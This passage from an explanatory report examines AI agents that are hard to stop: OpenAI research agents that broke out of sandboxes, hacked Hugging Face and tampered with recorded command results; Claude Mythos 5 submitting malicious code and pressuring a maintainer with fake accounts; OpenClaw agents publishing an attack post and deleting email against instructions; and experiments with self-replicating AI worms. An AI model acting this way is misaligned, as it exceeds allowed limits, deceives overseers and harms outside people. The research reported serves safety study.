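| Alert, 19 July | Research model's weights locked, by 23 July | About 4 days |
| Alert, 19 July | Another version of the model found and shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

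Most of the delay came before anyone decided to stop. A kill switch that worked as soon as the alert sounded would have shortened the 68 days by five and a half hours, or about a third of one per cent. However, those hours were unusually harmful. While responders investigated, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets and took administrator control of a cluster at OpenAI. Some of these agents, which ran on a different unreleased model, had regained control of the package service using keys and code that earlier agents had left there.

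OpenAI owned the package service through which the agents exchanged messages, so responders could cut off that channel once they acted. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 95 per cent of the agents' messages within the service went through one part of it. On 20 July staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They then blocked the research environment's access to the service and later removed it altogether.

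Shutting down the model took longer, even though every known copy was on OpenAI's systems. The company has kept the weights, but they are encrypted and its researchers cannot access them. GPT-5.6 Sol is a different case because customers use it with safeguards that the tests left out.

OpenAI has also changed its rules. Automatic monitors now check what models write as they work, and the most serious warnings go to staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a warning is a false alarm. As with the Chicago exchange's pause in 2010, they don't have to diagnose the problem first. On 27 June the default was to continue, so the run went on because nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

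OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the comparison favors the monitors because the company improved them using what it learned from this incident. An alert was also not enough on 27 June, when staff received one, understood much of it and let the run continue.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

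The 68-day history comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account. The company limited the outside inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the signs in May and the shutdown on 19 July. Nearly all the data it provided was from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, so the investigators could not ask why staff had let the tests continue.

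The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

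The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making mistakes and describing agents' behaviour too charitably. Agents had also tampered with the recorded result of at least one command in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

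The forecaster Peter Wildeford criticised the limits on the inquiry. His criticism matters most for the decisions of 27 June and 5 July, when people could have prevented the attack, because nobody independent has published an examination of them. The investigators did have good evidence of how the agents cooperated, including the agents' messages and unedited reasoning, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to see more.

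### A warning shot or poor security

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody ordered. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it "might be the last one we get". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seem ready to acknowledge what the attack implies. The incident also helped to prompt bills that would require kill switches.

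Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, is among those who take the less dramatic view that the agents did what they had been trained to do and security was poor. There is a lot of evidence for this. OpenAI rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, gave them impossible tasks, let them share a login and did not run its monitors on the tests. When it repeated the tests with the instructions and software that its customers use, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

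But behavior that training rewarded can still violate instructions. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified weakness, and agents quoted that limit while breaking it. A hundredfold reduction might also leave some risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. Seven attackers would have been a much weaker group than 700, but a single agent both found the credentials and was the first to get data out of Hugging Face.

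In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, calls OpenAI's statement about the incident "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He also points out that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly. Nobody at OpenAI chose to break into Hugging Face, so the ruling against Robert Morris, who broke in deliberately, does not settle who would be guilty here.

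People also disagree about whether "rogue" is the right word for the agents. It is accurate in the sense that they broke limits their operators had set, but it misleads if it suggests that they had turned against OpenAI or wanted freedom, since the evidence points to a narrow pursuit of test scores. The word can also draw attention away from the people who designed the training and decided to let the tests continue. Whatever the agents are called, a company that wants to prevent a repeat has to deal with both their behaviour and its own security.

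### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

In October 2026, Sourbut drew a more precise distinction between breaking in, breaking out and full escape. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. They did not achieve full escape, in which a model keeps running where its developer cannot switch it off.

None of the published accounts describes the research model's weights leaving OpenAI. The agents ran commands on other companies' machines and left programs and stolen data there, but the model directing them stayed on OpenAI's computers. When OpenAI stopped the runs, the agents stopped too, and the programs they had left behind received no new commands. This is an important difference from a worm, because each copy of a worm can keep running on its own.

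The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether people could shut down an escaped AI system, but much stronger evidence that a company can take weeks to stop an AI system even when it owns every machine the system runs on.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

An agent can also attack outside systems without first escaping its test environment. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

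The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why, and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, which suggests that it had not attacked simply because it took the project for part of the exercise. When the researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often said the attack would be harmful. What the model said was therefore a poor guide to what it would do, as with the OpenAI agents that described their attack as out of scope and continued.

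Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone cannot show whether the improvement is real or the models behave better when they detect a test. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Neither the maintainer nor Hugging Face had agreed to take part in a test. Both had to deal with an attack without knowing what was behind it, and only people elsewhere could switch the agents off.

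### When agents work against one another

Agents can also do damage by interfering with one another. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of agents that sabotaged one another over shared work. OpenAI's agents had similar conflicts even though they were mostly cooperating. One complained that another group's programs were blocking its own and had kept running despite its requests to pause. Another asked everyone to leave its files alone, then found that something had since overwritten them.

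The agents developed rules to prevent this. They posted "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a plan, and often obeyed these messages. But one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, then went ahead because nobody had replied. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys.

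A signature of this kind shows that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender has authority to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. McCone's proposal to give human instructions priority would have the same problem. OpenAI's responders avoided the problem by ending the runs directly.

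## AI models and agents that are hard to withdraw after release

OpenAI could restrict access to the research model that attacked Hugging Face because every known copy was on the company's own computers. A model is harder to withdraw after release. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. A developer that keeps the weights private can still switch the model off, but its customers may protest until it switches the model back on. When members of the public run their own AI agents, nobody else may know which computer to switch off.

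### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

When a company offers a model as an online service, every request goes to servers it controls, so it can refuse a customer, quickly change the model, or withdraw it. Someone who has downloaded the model's weights can run it on any sufficiently powerful computer without contacting the developer, who cannot tell that it is running and has no way to stop it. Taking down the original download page prevents people from getting new copies there but doesn't affect the copies they already have.

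Meta lost control of its LLaMA language models in 2023. It announced them in February and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to others. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not delete those on people's own computers. Within two weeks, programmers had the smallest version running on laptops. That July, Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available to almost anyone.

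Copies of a released model can spread within a few hours. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reports that several people had downloaded it before the deletion and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. A dangerous model would have been just as hard to retrieve, though the missed test doesn't mean that this one was harmful.

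Deleting most of the copies achieves little if people still want the model. If 1,000 people have it and 990 delete it on request, any of the other ten can publish it again, and there may soon be 1,000 copies once more. Some people prepare for removals. The website behind Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models as torrents that "can never be taken down". That claim is exaggerated, because a torrent stops working once nobody shares the file. Obscure models may well disappear, though popular ones probably won't.

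Websites that host models can still make a dangerous model harder to find. But *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones remained. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored", meaning that somebody had removed the safeguards. Anyone with the weights can try to do this, because some of a developer's safeguards are in the weights, which further training can change, and the rest are in the online service, which the downloader doesn't use.

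A developer can limit what a model can do before publishing it. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI measured its new model's ability to write exploits (programs that use a software weakness to break into a computer) and deliberately reduced it. Moonshot offered the model as an online service from 24 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, so it had eleven days in which it could still have decided to withhold them. Reducing an ability is more durable than training a model to refuse, but someone with enough computing power may be able to train the ability back in.

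### How far open models are behind

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can switch the model off, but an open-weight model that nobody can switch off may have the same ability within months. Withdrawing the closed model therefore gains roughly as much time as open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on 3 December. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind.

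The lag in hacking ability is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. That summer, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had reported a slightly smaller gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

| Ability and date | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
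|---|---|---|
| General, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Hacking, 16 October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

The two hacking figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between summer and October. The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and developers may have had equally good private ones earlier.

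If these lags persist, a company that withdraws a closed model because of its hacking ability will gain roughly half a year before people can download something similar. Developers could repair known weaknesses in important software in that time. But open-weight models are already good at hacking. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The code of a fix becomes public before users receive the update, and attackers can study the code to find the weakness.

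A model's size offers some protection. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, contains 2.8 trillion learned numbers. Even at half a byte each, the file would be 1.4 terabytes, and running it quickly requires far more memory than a home computer has. Most people would have to rent machines from a cloud provider, which could refuse them. This protection is temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

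### The case for publishing weights

Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can examine a downloaded model's inner workings, alter it, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. With a closed model, they need the developer's permission, as the investigators at OpenAI did when they could not run the research model.

Published weights also give more people access. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can modify these models to suit their needs and collaborate on them more easily. For example, a hospital could run one without sending patients' records to another company, and a university could adapt one to a language with few speakers. Both would also benefit from knowing that nobody could withdraw the model.

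An open-weight model that rarely refuses requests is as useful to a company under attack as it is to the attacker. After commercial models refused to analyse the July attack, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The same model worried safety researchers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave it tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could be misused, and that it refused none of them.

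A closed model could have met Hugging Face's need if its developer had already given trusted security teams a version with looser filters. The developer could then have cut off anyone who abused it. But such arrangements help only organisations that joined before an attack, and a small company or volunteer project may never be admitted.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to risk withholding a safe model or publishing a dangerous one. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, but it cannot take back a model it has published, and each capable release leaves governments with less that they can restrain. This favours waiting when a model would be the first of its kind available for download, but matters much less when people can already download an equally capable one.

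### GPT-4o: easy to remove, hard to give up

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which people had used in ChatGPT for more than a year. OpenAI had never published GPT-4o's weights, so removing it was technically easy. But many users protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Within days, paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o again.

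OpenAI later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model, particularly coming up with creative ideas, and that they had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) calls that style complacent and people-pleasing, and reports that some users had become attached to the model. A chatbot that flatters people may also give them bad advice, so the style that led users to defend GPT-4o was arguably a reason to replace it.

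OpenAI prepared the second removal more carefully. It added settings to newer models that let users choose a friendly tone or adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers were. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. This time it removed the model on schedule, 190 days after the first attempt.

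A share of 0.1 per cent still amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. It may also understate how popular GPT-4o was among those who had access to it, because OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers and did not say whether the 0.1 per cent was a share of them or of all ChatGPT users, including free ones.

Some users did not want to lose GPT-4o and tried to build replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported three days before the removal in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o and the other retired models available through its API, which lets other companies' software use them (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

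Sourbut had expected emotional attachment to be among the first obstacles to unplugging AI, and it delayed the removal of GPT-4o by six months. Users had no control over OpenAI's computers, but removing the model could cost the company some of their subscriptions. OpenAI was only simplifying its product range, and it might have ignored the same protest if it had found GPT-4o to be dangerous, so the delay is a poor guide to what would happen in an emergency. Attachment would be a more serious obstacle if users also had the weights, because the people who tried to rebuild GPT-4o could then have kept it.

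### An agent with an unknown operator

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, free software for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026 he rejected a small code improvement submitted by an AI agent named MJ Rathbun. He explains in a series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the project requires a human to take part in every contribution, and that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. On 11 February the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him on its own website. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its post.

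Nobody knew who was running the agent. It used OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Shambaugh asked everyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. An owner who seldom looks at an agent may not know what it has been doing. Meanwhile, the agent apologised but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

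The operator came forward anonymously later that month. In a statement reprinted on Shambaugh's website, The Shamblog, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator told the agent to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog frequently about the work, and set it up to check for replies on a schedule. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

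By this account, the operator did not order the attack or read it before it appeared. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to "act more professional" but left it running for six days after the post. The operator's one precaution was to run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect other people's reputations.

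OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. In this case, the file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be an "asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

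The operator's story is plausible but impossible to confirm. According to a log on The Shamblog, the agent worked day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. Nobody could have steered it the whole time, but someone could have stepped in for the hour or two the post took. The operator also has a reason to play down their part. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without direction, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a person wrote it while posing as an AI.

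Gizmodo was more sceptical that an AI had bullied someone. It pointed to templates on the agent's blog with blanks for the day's "key insight", which suggest that the agent was following instructions to write up everything as a discovery. This fits the operator's account. A post about a rejected contribution was part of the agent's routine, even if nobody had asked for a personal attack.

The case ended when Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and its GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that the public could still see what had happened. Finding the operator would have been slow if they had stayed silent. Shambaugh told Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that it would have taken one subpoena to get an email address from GitHub and another to trace that address through Google.

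Other people could have limited the agent without finding its operator. GitHub could have suspended the agent's account, which would have cut it off from matplotlib and taken down its website, which GitHub also hosted. The agent would have kept running and might have used another site. The companies that supplied its language models could have refused to serve it, but the operator switched between several of them so that none could see everything the agent did. An operator who used an open-weight model on their own computer would not have needed those companies.

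### Summer Yue's race to her computer

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting messages anyway. According to her posts, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on "like I was defusing a bomb".

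Yue, who called the episode a "rookie mistake", had tried the same task for weeks on a small test inbox, where it worked well. She thinks her real inbox was too large. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary (compaction). The summary left out her instruction to wait. The test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, in which case more trials on it would not have revealed the problem.

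She had also searched the agent's settings beforehand and deleted every instruction to be proactive that she could find, but she was not sure she had found them all. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reproduces an exchange in which Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply doesn't establish whether the agent still had the instruction when it deleted the emails or whether compaction had already removed it. Yue had just repeated the instruction in her question, and a language model can easily write a convincing confession from that.

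The agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails before Yue ended every process on the computer. The damage was probably limited, because archived mail still exists and most mail services keep deleted messages for a while. Sent messages are harder to reverse. The Daily Star also mentions a software engineer, Chris Boyd, whose OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages from his iMessage account. He could switch off the agent, but the recipients already had the messages.

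In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) treats Yue's agent and MJ Rathbun as signs of the same danger and writes that AI systems are now "resisting shutdown". Both agents did things their operators say they had not asked for, which supports part of his argument. But neither operator describes an agent that tried to keep itself running. Yue's agent continued until she ended its processes, and MJ Rathbun ran for six more days because its operator left it on.

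Yue needed a way to stop the program remotely that didn't depend on the agent obeying a message. A limit in the mail software could have helped even sooner, for instance by blocking the deletion of more than ten messages unless she approved it on her phone.

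## Experiments with AI that copies itself

A downloaded model normally spreads only when people pass it on. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether an AI system can copy itself. In experiments by three teams in 2026, AI models broke into other computers on test networks, installed working models there and, in some trials, continued spreading from the new machines. All three teams told the AI to spread, and their targets were easier to break into than most real ones.

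### What self-copying requires

To copy itself, an AI system must gain access to another machine and find enough computing power to run the model, on that machine or on one connected to it. It must then install a working copy, meaning the weights and the software that runs them and lets the model carry out commands. Finally, the copy must avoid removal long enough to make further copies. A closed model would first have to steal its own weights from its developer, while an open-weight model can transfer them from its current machine or download them again.

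*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland, Sourbut and colleagues, 2025) used 201 tasks to test separately the skills an AI would need to copy itself. No model could do everything. The AI Security Institute reported that models were good at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to install copies and keep access to them. It also cautioned that a model could pass every separate task and still fail at the whole sequence.

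Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the installation step. In December 2024 they reported that an open-weight model from Meta made working copies of itself in 50 per cent of trials, and one from Alibaba did so in 90 per cent. In a 2025 follow-up, a smaller Alibaba model succeeded in 70 per cent of trials. But the researchers had given the models access to the place where the copy would run, so the models did not have to break in.

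### Palisade's tests

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026), written for Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, added a break-in to the self-replication task. Each test gave an agent one simulated computer and a target running a website with one easily exploited weakness. The agent had to take control of the target, copy a model to it and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

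The open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and installed a Qwen model instead, so their results measure how well one AI can spread another.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Got a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
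| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

The Claude models' success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months. The oldest of them already took control of the target every time, so all of the improvement came in moving very large files and getting the model to run. Customers pay for those skills, so a developer can't easily withhold them as it might hacking skills. OpenAI's models also improved, from a success rate of zero with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4.

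These percentages exclude runs where the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15 per cent of all its runs. Excluding refusals makes sense for estimating what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker can reword the request or retrain an open-weight model until it complies. It makes less sense for estimating what happens when nobody is pushing the model to attack.

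Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and gave it one prompt. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, without further help, it copied itself to a machine in the United States, from there to Finland, and from there to India. The researchers had prepared one vulnerable machine for each step and stopped the chain after the third copy.

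If each attack succeeded 33 per cent of the time, a copy that attacked only one target would produce a third of a new copy on average, and the spread would die out. The reproduction number *R* rises above 1 if each copy attacks more than three suitable targets before someone removes it. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intruder, which would allow well over 200 attempts. That median probably overstates how long a copy would last, since most intruders don't begin by moving a hundred gigabytes. But even if copies lasted only a day, the main limit would be the supply of targets. Air and colleagues think the most likely bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right chips, but they did not test this.

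### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how an AI-driven worm spreads through a whole network. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's servers, office computers and small internet-connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip. In each of 15 trials, it started from one computer with no information about the others and ran for seven days without human help.

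On average the worm correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a copy on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. It spread to about one new machine every eight hours. The number of copies grew at a steady rate, rather than doubling at regular intervals, and then slowed as the remaining machines proved difficult. Because the spread was fastest at the start, the average trial must have reached half the network in less than six days.

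About 44 per cent of the worm's attempts gave it full control of a machine, and 88 per cent of those led to a running copy, so roughly 39 per cent of attempts produced one. The worm made up for failures by trying again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, five attempts per machine would infect 92 per cent of the network. The worm infected far fewer machines in a week, probably because its failures were concentrated on a few kinds of machine. It had particular trouble with web applications and Windows.

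Most of the 33 machines could not run the language model, so copies on them sent their questions to a model running elsewhere. The researchers ran all the models on a shared pool of chips to fit more trials onto limited equipment, so the main trials did not test whether the worm could install its model on a victim's computer. In separate tests, it did so in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm look faster than it would be on its own.

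Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after an attack or a copying attempt failed, though nobody had told it to. The researchers concluded that they could not trust any barrier the worm could reach, so they enforced containment from outside the virtual machines and inspected each machine directly instead of relying on its logs.

### Harder to patch, easier to notice

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. Slammer had one, so a single patch protected a computer from it. Guan's worm works out an attack for each machine, so a patch closes only one of its ways in. If a worm with an *R* of 3 exploits ten weaknesses equally often, patching one of them on every machine lowers *R* to 2.7, and owners would have to patch seven to bring *R* below 1.

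Guan and colleagues also added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given the published descriptions of the flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners had two months to install the fix before WannaCry spread, but they would have much less time against a worm that could use a flaw within days of its announcement.

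The worm has to be large to be adaptable. Slammer fitted into 404 bytes, while the larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests took up about 119 gigabytes, nearly 300 million times as much. Sending that over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes more than two and a half hours. Security experts say in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that such transfers would probably attract attention on a monitored network. Other signs include unexpected activity on expensive chips and newly installed software for running models. The worm would be harder to detect at an AI company, where all of these are routine.

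Guan and colleagues stress that their worm has no single point of control, because copies that lose contact with one model can switch to another. But only five of their 33 machines were meant to have chips suitable for running a model. If defenders disconnected those five and blocked the network's outside connections, the remaining copies would have no model to consult and could not plan new attacks. Powerful chips are therefore a partial choke point within one organisation. Across the internet, thousands of owners would have to act, and the worm could keep running if some did not.

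### Television boxes and household devices

That choke point would disappear if the model could run on cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman tested this for Anthropic in October in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it.

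Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the model ran very slowly, at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of one, so a plan of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes to write.

In a second experiment, described by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the researchers put a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. With GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to help analyse the July attack, the worm reached all eight computers in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 is much too large to run on a television box. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could run on cheap hardware and do many of the steps, but they made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they keep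 improving at their past rate.

Small models also did better when earlier copies left them notes. Nolan reports that the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Poliovirus gets better at spreading by passing on helpful mutations, and written notes could similarly help AI copies spread without any change to their weights.

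Saxton, who writes about AI security, tried a much smaller model on the inexpensive computer that controls the lights at home. It produced about 13 tokens a second, fast enough to be useful, and passed six of eight simple checks. In one of the two failures, it issued a command to turn on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices. This was one evening's test of one model, but it illustrates the trade-off between a model small enough to run quickly and one reliable enough to complete a long task.

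Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become a million in about two months. People would have far longer to respond than they had with Slammer, but removal could be as slow as it was with Conficker, since few people check whether a television box is infected. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make devices more secure and to prepare for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay".

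### How realistic the tests were

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, has said the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

Critics reply that the experimenters made it easy for the AI to spread. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that Anthropic's own software had launched the AI programs, that they had been told to spread, and that the target devices required no password. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, made a similar complaint about Palisade's tests, comparing such environments to "soft jelly". He thought the research was valuable, but expected much less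 alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

The researchers concede most of this. Zhou and Freeman call the results of their spreading test an upper bound, as Saxton notes, and say they do not yet have a full rogue replicator. Air and colleagues admit that real websites rarely store login details where theirs did. Guan and colleagues say their trials do not show whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many secure ones, or survive once defenders were looking for it. They deliberately gave it no way to hide. Avoiding removal is therefore the least tested of the four requirements.

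The attack on Hugging Face weakens part of the criticism, because OpenAI's agents got into a real company. But their model never left OpenAI's computers, so the attack is evidence about gaining access, not about installing copies. Hugging Face also locked the agents out within days, which supports O'Reilly's point about monitoring.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated all four requirements against defended machines, and the experiments don't support a date as precise as Amodei's. They do give reason to expect fewer failures in future. Guan's worm used a model from 2025, and most of its failed break-ins were due to faulty code. Newer models write much better code.

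### What a worm might cost

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the AI policy research non-profit GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) examined a more conventional danger, in which a person uses AI to write a worm like WannaCry and the worm then spreads without any AI inside it. They estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and that NotPetya, another 2017 worm, did about $10 billion. NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it caused severe harm worldwide. With modest changes to the code, either worm might have done around $100 billion of damage.

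Very few people can write such a worm, because it needs what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit". This is an attack that works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. They asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records to imagine an AI that anyone could download, that had no safeguards and that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work.

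| Estimate | Effect of AI reaching that level |
|---|---|
| Expected yearly damage from the first major worm, by the report's risk model | Rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Chance of at least one worm doing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026, median answer | Roughly triples |
| Expected total damage from such worms in 2026, median answer | Rises two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |

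Expected damage is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A 10 per cent chance of a worm that causes $100 billion in damage gives an expected loss of $10 billion, even though the most likely outcome is no such worm. The estimates are very uncertain, because only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they disagreed about how willing governments would be to release a worm. Halstead and Righetti advise readers to treat the numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates.

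The survey was also out of date when it appeared, because respondents answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, whose ability to write exploits was a large advance. The median expert thought AI would reach the imagined level in 2031, and the median forecaster said 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. The median answers favoured keeping such a model closed, with safeguards, or giving defenders a four-month head start before publishing its weights, though some respondents doubted that four months would be enough. None of these figures covers a worm that carries its own model, which could keep finding new ways in after owners had closed the first.

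### Released on purpose or spreading unasked

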